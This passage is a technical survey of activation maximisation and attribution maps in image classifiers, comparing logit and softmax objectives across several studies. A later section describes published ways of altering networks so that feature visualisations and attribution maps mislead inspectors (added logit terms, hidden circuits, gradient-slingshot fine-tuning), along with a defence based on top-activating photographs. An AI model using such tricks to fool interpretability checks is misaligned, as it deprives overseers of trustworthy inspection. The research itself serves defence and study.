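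As a remedy, the survey recommends looking for selective images, which excite the chosen unit more than any other unit in its layer, by maximising the softmax probability or its logarithm (the log-softmax). Either choice also removes the influence of anything that adds the same amount to every logit, such as the grass in the two-output classifier.

The two camps want to learn different things from the image. An image of an antelope's body gives a fair idea of what raises the hartebeest logit, but it does little to explain why the network classifies an animal as "hartebeest" rather than "impala".

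### How the log-probability includes the other classes

The logarithm of the softmax for class i is

log p_i = z_i − log Σ_j e^(z_j)

and its gradient with respect to the image is

∂log p_i/∂x = ∂z_i/∂x − Σ_j p_j · ∂z_j/∂x

The first term is the gradient that a search on the logit would follow. The second is the average of all the logits' gradients, weighted by each class's current probability. A feature therefore helps only if it raises the chosen logit more than it raises the weighted average of all the logits. Other classes influence the search in proportion to their probability, so those with a probability near zero have almost no effect.

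As a made-up example, suppose an antelope's body raises the hartebeest and impala logits at a rate of 1 each, and a long face raises only the hartebeest logit, at the same rate. Neither feature changes the other 998 logits. The table shows how each feature affects the log-probability of "hartebeest" at two stages of a search.

| Stage | Hartebeest probability | Impala probability | Effect of body | Effect of long face |
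|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank image | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Recognisable antelope | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

At first, the long face and the body count almost equally, because both distinguish a hartebeest from hundreds of unrelated classes. Once impala is the only other likely class, the face counts ten times as much as the body. Maximising the hartebeest logit would weight the two features equally throughout.

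The log-probability therefore doesn't remove shared features the way the logit difference removed grass from the lion image. The body still helps to separate both antelopes from everything else. Only subtracting the impala logit from the hartebeest logit would completely cancel the body's contribution.

Since the probabilities sum to one, we can also write the gradient as

∂log p_i/∂x = (1 − p_i) · (∂z_i/∂x − Σ_(j≠i) q_j · ∂z_j/∂x)

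where q_j = p_j/(1 − p_i) is class j's share of the probability that the chosen class does not have. The gradient of the probability itself is p_i times this, so the two differ only in length, as they did with two outputs. The large brackets on their own are the gradient of the log-odds, log(p_i/(1 − p_i)), which is the counterpart of the logit difference for any number of classes.

The probability and its logarithm rank all images in the same order, so an image that scores higher by suppressing other classes does so under both. If maximising one gives good images and maximising the other doesn't, the cause must be the search or the balance between the objective and the penalty, which weakens the argument from suppressed classes.

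At the start, with 1,000 classes and a blank image, p_i is about 0.001, so the gradient of the probability is about a thousandth as long as the gradient of its logarithm. The squared penalty stops an image from growing once 2λx equals the gradient. A penalty that suits the logit would therefore keep an image optimised for the probability close to grey. This might be why Simonyan and colleagues saw nothing prominent, since they do not mention adjusting the penalty when they switched to the probability.

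The 2019 survey also suggests that the probability did badly because it is hard to optimise, and that the other classes' logits may not be the cause. It reports that the log-softmax worked well in earlier experiments by some of the same researchers. There is also a theoretical reason for using the logarithm. Like Montavon and colleagues, the survey adds the log-probability of the class to the logarithm of an image prior. Each step follows the gradient of this sum and adds a little random noise, so that the search samples varied images of the class instead of settling on one.

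However, *Feature Visualization* reports that an equivalent trick worked no better than maximising the raw probability. The two reports may be compatible, because the experiments behind the survey's claim used a strong learned prior. If the search can only produce realistic pictures, it is difficult to suppress the other 999 classes without drawing an ostrich. With a weak prior, the search has many more ways to suppress them without drawing one. Settling the matter would take a measured comparison of the objectives on ImageNet, with the same prior and separately tuned settings, and nobody in this exchange published one.

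### A measured comparison on 3D shapes

Judging the images by eye is also risky because researchers usually tune the search until the images look good. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues say they chose their settings this way, and they found no correlation between how strongly an image activated a unit and how recognisable it was.

*DAM* (Tan, 2024) reports numbers for three-dimensional objects rather than images. The classifier was PointNet, which receives an object as a cloud of points and chooses among 40 classes such as airplane, chair and vase. Its accuracy was 89.2 per cent on ModelNet40, a collection of 12,311 computer-designed objects. To produce a maximising shape, Tan used a diffusion model, which starts with random points and removes noise in 250 steps. At each step, the gradient of the chosen objective pushed the points towards the target class. In the early steps, most of the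 push came from a second copy of the classifier that Tan had trained on noisy shapes.

Tan generated ten shapes per class and used several measures to compare the three objectives.

| Measure | Definition | Logit | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate (higher is better) | Share of shapes that the classifier assigns to the target class | 99.0% | 99.7% | 61.5% |
| Modified inception score (higher is better) | How much the classifier's probabilities differ between pairs of generated shapes; the minimum is 1 | 1.049 | 1.134 | 1.781 |
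| Fréchet inception distance (lower is better) | Difference between generated and real shapes in the mean and spread of PointNet's internal activations | 0.049 | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| Chamfer distance (lower is better) | Average distance from a point in a generated shape to the nearest point in a real one | 0.054 | 0.055 | 0.045 |
| Earth mover's distance (lower is better) | How far the points must travel to turn one shape into the other | 134.69 | 142.26 | 133.97 |
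| PCAMS (higher is better) | Inception score minus the average of the logarithms of the Fréchet and Chamfer distances | 4.01 | 4.83 | 5.68 |

Tan concludes that the log-probability works best, and it scores best on every measure except the success rate, which is the measure closest to the hartebeest problem. If maximising a logit usually produced shapes that activated another unit more, the logit's success rate would be low, but it was 99 per cent. The classifier failed to recognise more than a third of the shapes produced by maximising the log-probability. However, ModelNet40 has far fewer classes than ImageNet, so similar classes like the two antelopes should be rarer.

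The modified inception score is difficult to interpret because misclassified shapes raise it. If the classifier recognised every generated airplane with complete certainty, it would give them all the same probabilities, and comparing them would produce the lowest possible score, 1. In another of Tan's tests, a different generator had a success rate of only 3.8 per cent but scored 1.412, well above the logit and the probability here. This explanation assumes that the score compares shapes of the same class. The formula doesn't specify this, but a score near 1 would be hard to get by comparing shapes that the classifier had correctly sorted into 40 different classes. Part of the log-probability's high score may therefore reflect its failures, and the score is a direct input to PCAMS.

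The Fréchet distance is stronger evidence. It is about five times as large for the logit as for the log-probability, and Tan notes that the logit's airplanes had more stray points while the probability's were malformed. But the diffusion model also received the class label, so it could draw an airplane without much help from the classifier. A weak push from the classifier would produce realistic shapes that often fail the classification test, which resembles the log-probability's results. This can't be the whole explanation, because with the same settings the probability has an even smaller gradient, yet it had the highest success rate of the three objectives. Tan lists one strength for the push and doesn't discuss tuning it separately for each objective. The choice of objective made a large difference in this experiment, but the reason remains unclear.

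### Three kinds of elephant

Attribution maps show the effect of the softmax more clearly, because they start from a photograph for which the close competing classes are already known. Zintgraf, Cohen and Welling (2016), in *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much each part of a photograph contributes to an output. Their method replaces a 10 × 10 pixel patch with content that fits the surrounding pixels and records how much the output changes. It does this 20 times per patch and averages the results. It then moves the patch across the photograph and gives each pixel the average value of all the patches that covered it. In the finished map, red marks evidence for the class and blue marks evidence against it.

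The researchers applied this to AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, and mapped the three highest-scoring classes both before the softmax (logits) and after it (probabilities). For a photograph of an elephant, all three classes were kinds of elephant. The logit maps looked much alike, because the same characteristics identify every kind. The probability maps looked quite different, and showed that the ears were crucial for choosing one kind over the others. The revised version of the paper, *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (2017), keeps the example.

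This follows from the gradient formula. When three elephant classes hold most of the probability, a feature that raises all three logits equally has little effect on how the classes share it. The ears remain because they affect the three logits differently.

The trunk may be why all three leading classes are elephants, so the second set of maps doesn't show that the network ignores trunks. The logit maps are better for finding such features, but they don't show how the network chose among the three classes. Zintgraf and colleagues also point out that when covering a patch lowers the probability of a class, the patch may have contained evidence for that class, or covering it may have made another class more likely. Comparing the probability maps with the logit maps can show which happened. Activation maximisation allows the same comparison if one search is run on the logit and another on the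 log-probability or log-odds.

### Several concepts in one class unit

Even with the right objective, one image may not be enough to describe a unit. The "grocery store" unit has to respond to both rows of vegetables and shopfronts, since ImageNet has photographs of both under that label. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, call these types of image the unit's facets. They suspected that ordinary activation maximisation mixes facets, with different parts of the image developing towards different ones.

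Their method, multifaceted feature visualisation, gives each facet a search of its own. For each class, it works as follows:

1. Run the roughly 1,300 training photographs of the class through CaffeNet, and record the 4,096 activations of the penultimate layer for each photograph.
2. Reduce each list of activations to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the combinations of activations that vary most between photographs.
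3. Arrange the photographs on a flat map with t-SNE, an algorithm that places photographs with similar activations close together.
4. Divide the map into ten clusters with k-means, which groups the photographs around ten centres.
5. Average the 15 photographs nearest to the centre of each cluster, pixel by pixel.
6. Run activation maximisation ten times, starting from each of these averages instead of from random pixels.

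All ten searches maximise the same logit, with the same penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels and the same random shifts of the image, but each starts from a different image. For "bell pepper", the searches produced a single red pepper on white, a group of red peppers, yellow peppers, and green peppers on the plant. For "movie theater", they produced rows of seats and the outside of the building by day and by night. The "bow tie" images included people and cats wearing bow ties.

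Two of the images for "grocery store" clearly show the problem the hartebeest example describes. CaffeNet's most probable labels for them were "custard apple" and "fig", with "grocery store" second. The researchers attribute this to the training photographs, many of which show rows of apples or artichokes and could just as well have been labelled as the fruit or vegetable. They believe a search without penalties or a chosen starting image would surely have made "grocery store" the most probable label. The mismatch therefore depends on the constraints as well as the objective.

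A search on the log-probability would probably have avoided these images. Once "fig" had much of the probability, any change that raised the fig logit faster than the grocery-store logit would have lowered the grocery-store log-probability. But rows of fruit do raise the grocery-store logit, and this might not have been visible in an image optimised for log-probability. The logit is the better choice here for listing the concepts that a unit responds to, but it is misleading for predicting which pictures the network will label "grocery store".

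When the search maximised the unit for "fishing reel" from a starting image that contained a fish, it added more fish and no reels. The training photographs for this class include people with their catch, and the unit seems to have learned to respond to fish. The network may still not classify a fish as a fishing reel, because a fish may raise the logits of ImageNet's fish classes much more.

The method can also miss facets. When the researchers started the search from images of stuffed peppers, it produced whole peppers. They suggest that the unit may never have learned to associate stuffing with peppers. But whole peppers are also much more common in the training photographs and share the same shiny skin and colours, so the search may have drifted towards them. A missing facet is therefore weak evidence that the unit doesn't respond to it. The researchers also set the number of facets by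 hand, at ten.

The images depend on more than their starting points. When Nguyen and colleagues began from a blend of two photographs from different clusters, the search usually ended at one facet or the other, rarely at a mixture. It also changed details, so an image that began with one ostrich could end with several.

*Feature Visualization* finds facets without photographs. It optimises several images at once and adds a term to the objective that rewards them for differing from each other. A single image made one hidden neuron appear to respond to the tops of dogs' heads. Some of the varied images had no eyes, which suggested that the neuron mostly responds to fur texture, and real photographs broadly confirmed this. However, rewarding difference can add details unrelated to the neuron.

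Class units seem to respond to less varied objects than the hidden units just before them. In CaffeNet's last two hidden layers, Nguyen and colleagues found units that responded to quite different objects, including one that responded to turtles, scuba divers, whales and sharks. The facets of a class unit all belong to the same label, but many are still separate concepts, so a maximising image of a green pepper on a chopping board doesn't show that the board or the green colour must be present for the unit to activate.

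### Recent practice

Researchers still use both objectives. DEXTER, the 2025 method that searches for words instead of pixels, maximises the logarithm of the class probability. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) maximise the logit because, as Simonyan and colleagues pointed out in 2013, a high probability may only mean that the other logits are low. Zhu and Cangelosi don't discuss the opposite problem, in which the class has a high logit but another class has an even higher one.

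The study covers three convolutional networks (MobileNet, InceptionV3 and ResNet50V2) and one vision transformer, ViT-B/16. A vision transformer divides a picture into patches and combines information from all of them in every layer, whereas the early layers of a convolutional network combine only neighbouring pixels. The search adjusts the strengths and positions of the waves that make up an image (its Fourier components) rather than adjusting the pixels directly, which reduces the fine noise that spoils ordinary searches. Each of the 1,000 steps also applies a random change to the image, such as a small shift or rotation.

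For "ladybug", all four networks gave red and black spotted patterns, and for "monarch butterfly" they gave orange and black wings. MobileNet's images repeated the same small motif many times. The transformer's images were more diffuse and had no clear outlines. Zhu and Cangelosi suggest that larger networks may produce more abstract images. The transformer was by far the largest of the four, with 86 million parameters against about 26 million for the next largest, but it also had a different design, so the comparison can't separate the effects of size and design. The researchers judged the images by eye.

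Activation maximisation remains difficult on deep networks. To address this, Fel, Boissin and colleagues constrained the waves more tightly in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023). They keep the strength of each wave at its typical value in natural photographs and let the search change only its position, so the image has a realistic balance of coarse and fine detail from the start.

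Constraints like these strongly affect what an image with a high logit looks like, as another of Zhu and Cangelosi's experiments shows. They again maximised the logit of a chosen class, but started from a photograph and let each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, change by at most 0.01 for ResNet50V2 and 0.05 for the transformer. After 30 steps, the networks labelled a photograph of a ladybug as a monarch butterfly, although it still looked like a ladybug. Maximising the logit had kept the search on the chosen class, as Simonyan and colleagues intended, but had not added any visible part of a butterfly.

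## Networks altered so that single output neurons mislead

Maximising a single logit can mislead even in an ordinary network, as the hartebeest and grocery-store images showed. Anyone who can edit the network can make the problem much worse by adding the same quantity to every logit. This changes what each output neuron responds to but not the network's predictions, because the softmax cancels anything added equally to all the logits. Comparing the output neurons with each other removes the added quantity, but it doesn't help against a network that behaves differently on synthetic images than on photographs.

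### A term added to every logit

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, demonstrated this on VGG19, an ImageNet classifier. Its last pooling layer divides the picture into a grid of 7 × 7 positions, with 512 channels at each. They summed the activations of all the channels at the top-left position, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result, t, to all 1,000 logits:

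z_i′ = z_i + t, where t = 10 Σ_k A_00k

Here A_00k is the activation of channel k at the top-left position. Suppose the logits for "soccer ball" and "golf ball" are 20 and 15 and the corner activations sum to 40. The new logits are 420 and 415, which give the same probabilities as the old ones but depend mostly on the corner of the picture.

Lerma and Lucas then computed attribution maps with Grad-CAM. This method weights each channel by how strongly it affects a chosen score, adds up the weighted activations, and shows the result as a heatmap over the picture. In a photograph of a soccer ball on a marked field, the original network's maps for "soccer ball" highlighted the ball, whether the score was the logit or the probability, and its map for "maze" highlighted the lines on the grass. In the altered network, the logit maps for both classes highlighted the upper-left corner instead. A photograph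 of a dog gave a similar result. The probability maps did not change in any of these examples.

The position of the bright spot is slightly puzzling, because standard Grad-CAM averages each channel's gradient over all positions, which should spread the effect of t over the whole map. Lerma and Lucas may have used a version that keeps the positions separate. The general result holds either way, because t changes the gradient of every logit but can't change the gradient of any probability.

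Further training doesn't remove the added term either. Since t raises all the logits equally, its effect on the loss is the sum of the derivatives p_i − y_i for the individual logits:

∂L/∂t = Σ_i (p_i − y_i) = 1 − 1 = 0

Backpropagation therefore sends no training signal through the added connection, and all the other weights change exactly as they would in the original network. Lerma and Lucas point out that this holds even for training from scratch, so a network with the same initial weights would end with the same weights with or without the connection. The factor of 10 is a fixed constant, but even if it were a trainable weight, its gradient would be zero and only weight decay could shrink it.

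Attribution maps can also highlight an area outside the object because the network relies on that area. Lerma and Lucas give the example of a classifier trained on horse photographs that all carry a watermark. A map that marks the watermark is correct, because the network uses it to recognise horses. The altered VGG19 still uses the ball to recognise a ball, so the map that highlights a different area is wrong.

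The experiment covered only attribution maps, but activation maximisation follows the same gradients. Maximising the logit of any of the 1,000 classes in the altered network should fill the upper-left part of the image with patterns that excite as many channels as possible. Maximising the log-probability would proceed exactly as in the original network.

Anyone who inspects the altered network's structure will find the extra connection. A less visible version would add the same set of numbers to the weights of every output neuron, which needs no new connection. Subtracting the average of all the logits from each one fixes both versions, because it removes anything added equally to all of them, even if nobody knows what was added.

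### Logits as densities

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, had already argued more generally that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own", because one can add the same function g(x) of the picture to all the logits without changing any probability. This raises the question of why logit gradients usually highlight the object in the picture if they could be anything.

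Their proposed answer starts from another way to read a logit. Suppose that e^(z_i) measures how common the picture x is with the label i:

p(x, i) = e^(z_i(x)) / Z

The constant Z is the sum of e^(z_i) over all possible pictures and classes, which makes the probabilities sum to one. Dividing p(x, i) by its sum over all labels gives the probability of label i for a given picture. Z cancels, leaving the softmax. Every softmax classifier therefore contains a model of how likely pictures are, although nobody trained it for that purpose. A logit is the logarithm of a probability density plus an unknown constant, which is why Srinivas and Fleuret call it an unnormalised log-density.

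If all classes are equally common, the picture with the highest lion logit is the most likely picture of a lion under this density. Activation maximisation then searches for the density's peaks, and the version that adds random noise at each step draws varied samples from it. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that images produced this way may be of limited use for explaining how a classifier tells classes apart, because they show which pictures are likely under the density.

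In the zebra and lion classifier, for example, raising the grass weight from 1 to 10 in both units multiplies the likelihood of a picture with one unit of grass, relative to a picture with none, by e⁹, or about 8,100, for both zebras and lions.

The formula for the softmax makes the connection to image priors explicit:

z_i = log p_i + log Σ_j e^(z_j)

Maximising a logit is therefore the same as maximising the log-probability of the class plus a second term that measures how likely the picture is in general. Montavon and colleagues similarly added a model of real pictures to the log-probability, but they trained that model on pictures. Ordinary training does not directly constrain the second term of the logit.

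### Changing the density through training

Srinivas and Fleuret suggested that logit gradients look sensible because the probability density implicit in an ordinary classifier happens to resemble the distribution of real pictures. To test this, they trained four versions of ResNet-18, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They trained one normally and gave each of the other three an extra loss term that acted on the logit of the correct class.

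Score-matching makes the hidden density more like that of the training pictures. It compares the slopes of the two log-densities, so it doesn't need the constant Z. It pushes the density towards having a peak at each training picture, where the slope is zero and the logit falls in every direction. Srinivas and Fleuret estimated the curvature around a picture by adding a little random noise to it and measuring how much the logit changed. They also added a penalty against extreme curvature, because the method otherwise tends to put an infinitely sharp peak on every training picture.

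Anti-score-matching instead makes the logit rise when noise is added, up to a set limit. The last version penalized the squared length of the logit's gradient, which stops the logit from changing too quickly as the pixels change.

The researchers then ran activation maximisation on the logits of all four networks and gave the resulting images to a separately trained classifier. The last column shows how often that classifier recognised the intended class.

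| Training | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | Maximising images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score-matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Gradient-length penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |

Anti-score-matching lowered accuracy by about 3 points and the recognition rate by 43 points. Score-matching lowered accuracy more but raised the recognition rate. A classifier's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how its maximising images will look. The results also fit the idea that the images depend on the hidden density, since the images improved when training brought that density closer to the data and became much worse when training moved it further away.

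The best images came from the gradient-length penalty, which isn't designed to match the data. Srinivas and Fleuret found this surprising and suggested that the penalty improves the density indirectly. A simpler possibility is that smoother logits make the searches less noisy, regardless of the density. Score-matching also smooths the logits, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. The four networks also make different predictions, so part of the difference in the images may come from how they classify. Running the same searches on the log-probability would have helped to show how much of the difference came from the part of the logits that the softmax cancels.

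They also tested attribution maps by replacing the pixels that a map ranked as least important with the picture's average colour and checking whether the ordinary network still classified the picture correctly. Maps from the score-matched and gradient-penalty networks identified the unimportant pixels better than the ordinary network's own map did. It is odd for another network's gradients to explain a classifier better than the classifier's own do, unless the maps mostly show where the object is.

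The experiment doesn't explain why an ordinary network's hidden density should resemble the data. The resemblance is imperfect, since the ordinary ResNet-18's hidden density was higher for noisy pictures than for real ones. Yet the other classifier recognised 59 per cent of the ResNet-18's maximising images, when random guessing would have given 1 per cent. Srinivas and Fleuret mention that stochastic gradient descent may act like a mild penalty on the length of the gradient, but they leave the question open.

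### Why ordinary logits are not arbitrary

The conservation law described for the two-output classifier limits how arbitrary a trained network's logits can be. The average logit depends on the average of the output neurons' weights. Stochastic gradient descent leaves that average of the weights unchanged, and weight decay only shrinks it. Output weights usually start as small random numbers that mostly cancel, so with 100 classes their average is typically about a tenth as large as a single weight. The average logit therefore varies little from picture to picture compared with the individual logits.

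If the average logit were exactly constant, the probabilities would determine every logit:

z_i = log p_i − (1/C) Σ_j log p_j + constant

Here C is the number of classes. There would be no room left for an arbitrary g(x). The argument of Srinivas and Fleuret shows what a softmax classifier could contain, and an ordinary training run is unlikely to produce the extreme cases. (The law doesn't protect networks trained with Adam on more than two classes, or with penalties that act directly on a logit, such as score-matching.)

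The formula also shows that an ordinary logit rises when the log-probability of its class rises relative to the average log-probability of all the classes, most of which may be unrelated to it. So although removing a term shared by all the classes prevents that term from making a logit misleading, it doesn't solve the problem of the hartebeest and the impala.

### Explanations that compare classes

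Wang and Wang, in *Why Not Other Classes?*, a conference paper from 2022, turned this into a method for attribution maps. With two output neurons, they recommend explaining the logit difference. With more classes there are several ways to make the comparison. One can subtract the average map of all the other classes from the map of the chosen class, or subtract only the map of the strongest competitor. Wang and Wang prefer a weighted average:

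φ_weighted = φ_i − Σ_(j≠i) q_j φ_j

Here φ_i is the map for class i, and the weights q_j are the same as in the gradient of the log-odds for ImageNet classifiers, so the most likely competing classes get the most weight. For gradient-based maps, the weighted comparison therefore gives the same pattern as explaining the probability directly, which can be done without computing 1,000 separate maps. Every version of the comparison cancels a term added to all the logits.

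They tested it on VGG-16, fine-tuned to recognise 200 bird species, using photographs for which the second most likely species had a probability above 0.1. In each photograph, they blurred everything except the areas that a Grad-CAM map marked as evidence for that second species. They then measured the second species' share of the top two species' combined probability. They repeated the test keeping only the areas marked as evidence against the second species. If the map is good, the share should rise in the first test and fall in the second.

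In *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated the experiment with their own code. They also blurred the same number of pixels for both kinds of map, so that neither could gain an advantage from more blurring.

| Areas left sharp | Study | Share before blurring | Share with logit map | Share with weighted map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for the species | Wang and Wang | 0.290 | 0.406 | 0.776 |
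| Evidence against the species | Wang and Wang | 0.290 | 0.418 | 0.137 |
| Evidence for the species | Eriksson and colleagues | 0.288 | 0.461 | 0.759 |
| Evidence against the species | Eriksson and colleagues | 0.288 | 0.402 | 0.199 |

With the logit maps, the species gained probability in both tests. In the original study, it gained slightly more from the areas that supposedly counted against it. The weighted maps moved its share of the probability in the expected direction each time. The comparison slightly favours the weighted maps, because the test measures competition between two species, which the logit maps don't try to represent.

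Wang and Wang changed every pixel in ImageNet photographs slightly in the direction given by an explanation, which amounts to a few steps of activation maximisation starting from a photograph. Following the logit's gradient raised the logit but didn't reliably raise the probability or accuracy, while following the weighted gradient raised both probability and accuracy. Eriksson and colleagues found the same pattern in nine networks, after correcting an error in the published equations and learning from Wang and Wang that the actual limit on pixel changes was three times the reported one. They could not reproduce the look of the original heatmaps, since theirs had much larger negative areas.

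Subtracting the plain average of the other classes' maps made almost no visible difference on the bird photographs. Wang and Wang attribute this to positive and negative contributions cancelling out across the 199 other species. The same result follows from the conservation law if the output layer started with small random weights, because the average logit then has little influence on any map. Subtracting the average protects against a term that someone has added to every logit, but it barely changes the logit maps of an ordinary network.

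Other attribution methods show a similar difference between logits and comparisons between classes. Gu, Yang and Tresp, in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018), studied a photograph containing a zebra and an elephant. An established method that passes a class's score back through the network layer by layer produced almost identical maps for the two labels, and both maps marked both animals. Their contrastive version marked only the zebra for "zebra". *Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses no gradients. It covers parts of a photograph according to each channel's activation and measures the effect on the score. In a photograph of a dog and a cat, its map for "tiger cat" included the dog when the score was the logit, but only the cat when the score was the probability.

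Wang and Wang found that logit maps were better at locating the object, while probability maps were better at showing what separates the classes. They don't recommend abandoning logits. For activation maximisation, the corresponding choice is between maximising a logit and maximising a log-probability, log-odds or difference of two logits. In Lerma and Lucas's tests, attribution maps for probabilities and log-probabilities mostly looked the same.

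Srinivas and Fleuret acknowledge that the gradient of the log-probability can also be manipulated. Their example adds a small, rapid wave, ε sin(mx), to the loss. If ε is 0.001 and m is 1,000,000, the loss never changes by more than 0.001, but its slope along one pixel can change by as much as 1,000. A search that followed this slope would get stuck on the nearest ripple. Unlike a term shared by all the logits, the wave changes the probabilities slightly. Srinivas and Fleuret add that when a network is nearly certain, the gradient of the loss is already close to zero, so even accidental noise from training can dominate it.

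### Networks that treat synthetic images differently

Maximising images can also mislead, independently of the softmax, if someone has altered the network to control them. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) built networks that respond normally to photographs but produce any maximising image the builder wants. In one example, an output neuron recognises photographs of feathers, but its maximising image shows a donut.

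They started with Inception-V1, an ImageNet classifier, and trained a small additional classifier, E, to output 1 for photographs and 0 for the images that occur during activation maximisation. This is an easy task because the search starts from random noise and never produces anything that looks quite like a photograph. If F is the activation of the original feather neuron and D that of the donut neuron, the circuit amounts to

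A = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F − k(1 − E))

where k is a very large number and A is the new feather neuron. For a photograph, E is 1, so the first term is zero and A equals F. During activation maximisation E is 0, the second term is zero, and the search follows the donut neuron.

Geirhos and colleagues gave every output neuron a circuit of this kind and scrambled all the maximising images. Accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.15 to 68.74 per cent, because E was right 99.49 per cent of the time. In another version, the maximising images showed the Mona Lisa.

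Comparing output neurons doesn't help here, because a synthetic donut raises the scrambled network's feather neuron above the others. Maximising the logit, the log-probability or any difference between "feather" and another class would therefore lead the search to a donut. The network would then classify the image as a feather with high probability, so checking the probability of the finished image wouldn't reveal the problem either. The same circuit would work on a classifier with one output neuron, because a network's behaviour on photographs places few limits on its behaviour on other images. Lerma and Lucas, by contrast, left the predictions unchanged on every input.

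The researchers altered a hidden layer of another network, ResNet-50, so that its maximising images were misleading, without using an additional classifier. They added units that stay at zero for photographs and become active only when the original units respond much more strongly than to any photograph, which usually happens during activation maximisation. All 512 units in the layer then had nearly the same maximising image, and the network's accuracy did not change.

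Geirhos and colleagues doubt that anyone will often use these tricks in practice. They built the networks to raise the question of whether synthetic images also activate unusual units in ordinary networks. They then compared the activations in each layer for two photographs of the same class, for photographs of different classes, and for a photograph and a maximising image of the same class. The maximising images mostly activated different units from the photographs. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that such images don't explain how networks process natural pictures. That conclusion is strong, since an image can activate unusual units and still correctly show that a neuron responds to stripes. But the result does mean that the response to stripes needs to be confirmed on photographs.

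They also proved that a unit's highest and lowest values, together with the images that produce them, are not enough to predict its response to other images. This is true even for a weighted sum of two pixels. Suppose each pixel ranges from 0 to 1, one unit has the weights 3 and 1, and another has the weights 1 and 3. Both units have a maximum of 4 when both pixels are 1 and a minimum of 0 when both are 0. But when the first pixel is 1 and the second is 0, the first unit's response is 3 and the second unit's is 1. The squared penalty would distinguish these two units, but it is not guaranteed to distinguish deeper ones.

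### Checking the images against photographs

Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024) showed in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* that an attacker does not need to add a circuit, which is easy to find by inspecting the network. They fine-tuned a network's existing weights so that searches for a maximising image from the usual starting points led towards an image of their choice, while the network's responses to photographs stayed nearly the same. In a ResNet-50, the maximising image for "wolf spider" took on the eyes and fur of a Dalmatian, and accuracy fell from 76.13 to 75.13 per cent. In a small demonstration with two-dimensional inputs, they manipulated a softmax probability instead of a logit, so maximising probabilities does not protect against this attack.

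Their defence is to look at the real photographs that activate the neuron most. The attack has to preserve the network's responses to photographs, so the top photographs should still show the neuron's true class. For the "wolf spider" neuron, the top 100 photographs before and after the attack had a Jaccard similarity of 0.56, so about 72 appeared in both sets. Most of the top photographs still showed spiders after the attack, but the first one showed a Dalmatian. Someone who looked at only that photograph would have thought the fake image was genuine.

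Bareeva and colleagues also tested the defence on a weapon detector that they had trained to treat assault rifles as harmless. They altered the detector so that the maximising image for its internal assault-rifle feature showed a penguin. None of the 100 photographs that most activated the feature showed a penguin, and their similarity to the original set was 0.84.

The defence needs a labelled collection of photographs that includes whatever the neuron responds to, and Bareeva and colleagues warn that it may work less well on unusual inputs. It also assumes that the attacker has not changed the neuron's responses to photographs. Bareeva and colleagues cite earlier work by Nanfack and others in which fine-tuning changed which photographs activated a neuron most. A neuron's top photographs also cannot separate things that usually occur together, such as lawn mowers and grass. Erasing one of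 the two and measuring the change in the network's probabilities can separate them, and this does not rely on a synthetic image or a single logit.

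## A two-output digit classifier with a secret labelling rule

A network's maximising images can be uninformative even if nobody has tampered with it. This can happen when one label covers two opposite kinds of picture and the other covers everything in between. In 2023, Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, trained a small classifier on labels like these and challenged others to work out the labelling rule.

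Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who explain networks by their internal computations, often choose the models and tasks they test their methods on. In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Casper explains that he wanted a test they couldn't choose for its convenience. He took MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits, and invented a rule that put about half of the images in class 0 and the rest in class 1. He published the trained network but not the labels. A winning entry had to recover the rule and explain how the network computes its answer. As hints, Casper said that the network was right on 95.58 per cent of the test images, that the rule could be stated in one sentence, and that a certain picture of a handwritten "1" might help.

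The network has two convolutional layers, a penultimate layer of 200 neurons and two output neurons. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved the challenge at a hackathon. Heimersheim, writing as StefanHex (2023), described the solution that May in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges*.

### One direction, two arms

Since only the logit difference affects the prediction, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn subtracted the 200 weights of the class-0 output from those of the class-1 output. The resulting 200 numbers define a direction in the space of penultimate activations. They ran activation maximisation on this direction and got no clear picture.

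They then looked at how real digits were spread in the penultimate layer. Principal component analysis reduced the 200 activations for each image to two numbers, which together accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation. Plotted this way, the images formed a V, with class 0 at the corner and class 1 along the two arms. The logit-difference direction ran along the axis of the V, so the logit difference measures how far an image is from the corner but not which arm it is on.

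Maximising the direction of each arm also gave nothing clear at first. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn learned more by running activation maximisation on each of the 200 individual neurons. They noticed mostly two kinds of image, one with the shape of a "1" and the other with the same shape inverted, a dark stroke on a bright background. The neurons with "1" shapes mattered for the right arm, and those with inverted shapes mattered for the left.

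So they plotted Casper's hint, which was one of the MNIST images. It lay further out on the right arm than any other image. The image at the tip of the left arm was a handwritten "0", which didn't seem to be a useful clue. But when they inverted the hint, the inverted image fell exactly in the direction of the left arm.

They concluded that an image belongs to class 1 if it strongly resembles either the "1" or its inverse, and to class 0 otherwise. Of the 60,000 MNIST training images, about 17,000 are in class 1 because they resemble the "1", and about 14,000 because they resemble its inverse. The remaining images, about 29,000, are in class 0.

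### The rule as a formula

To measure the resemblance, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn multiplied each pixel of an image by the corresponding pixel of the hint minus one half, and added up the results:

s(x) = Σ_k x_k (c_k − ½)

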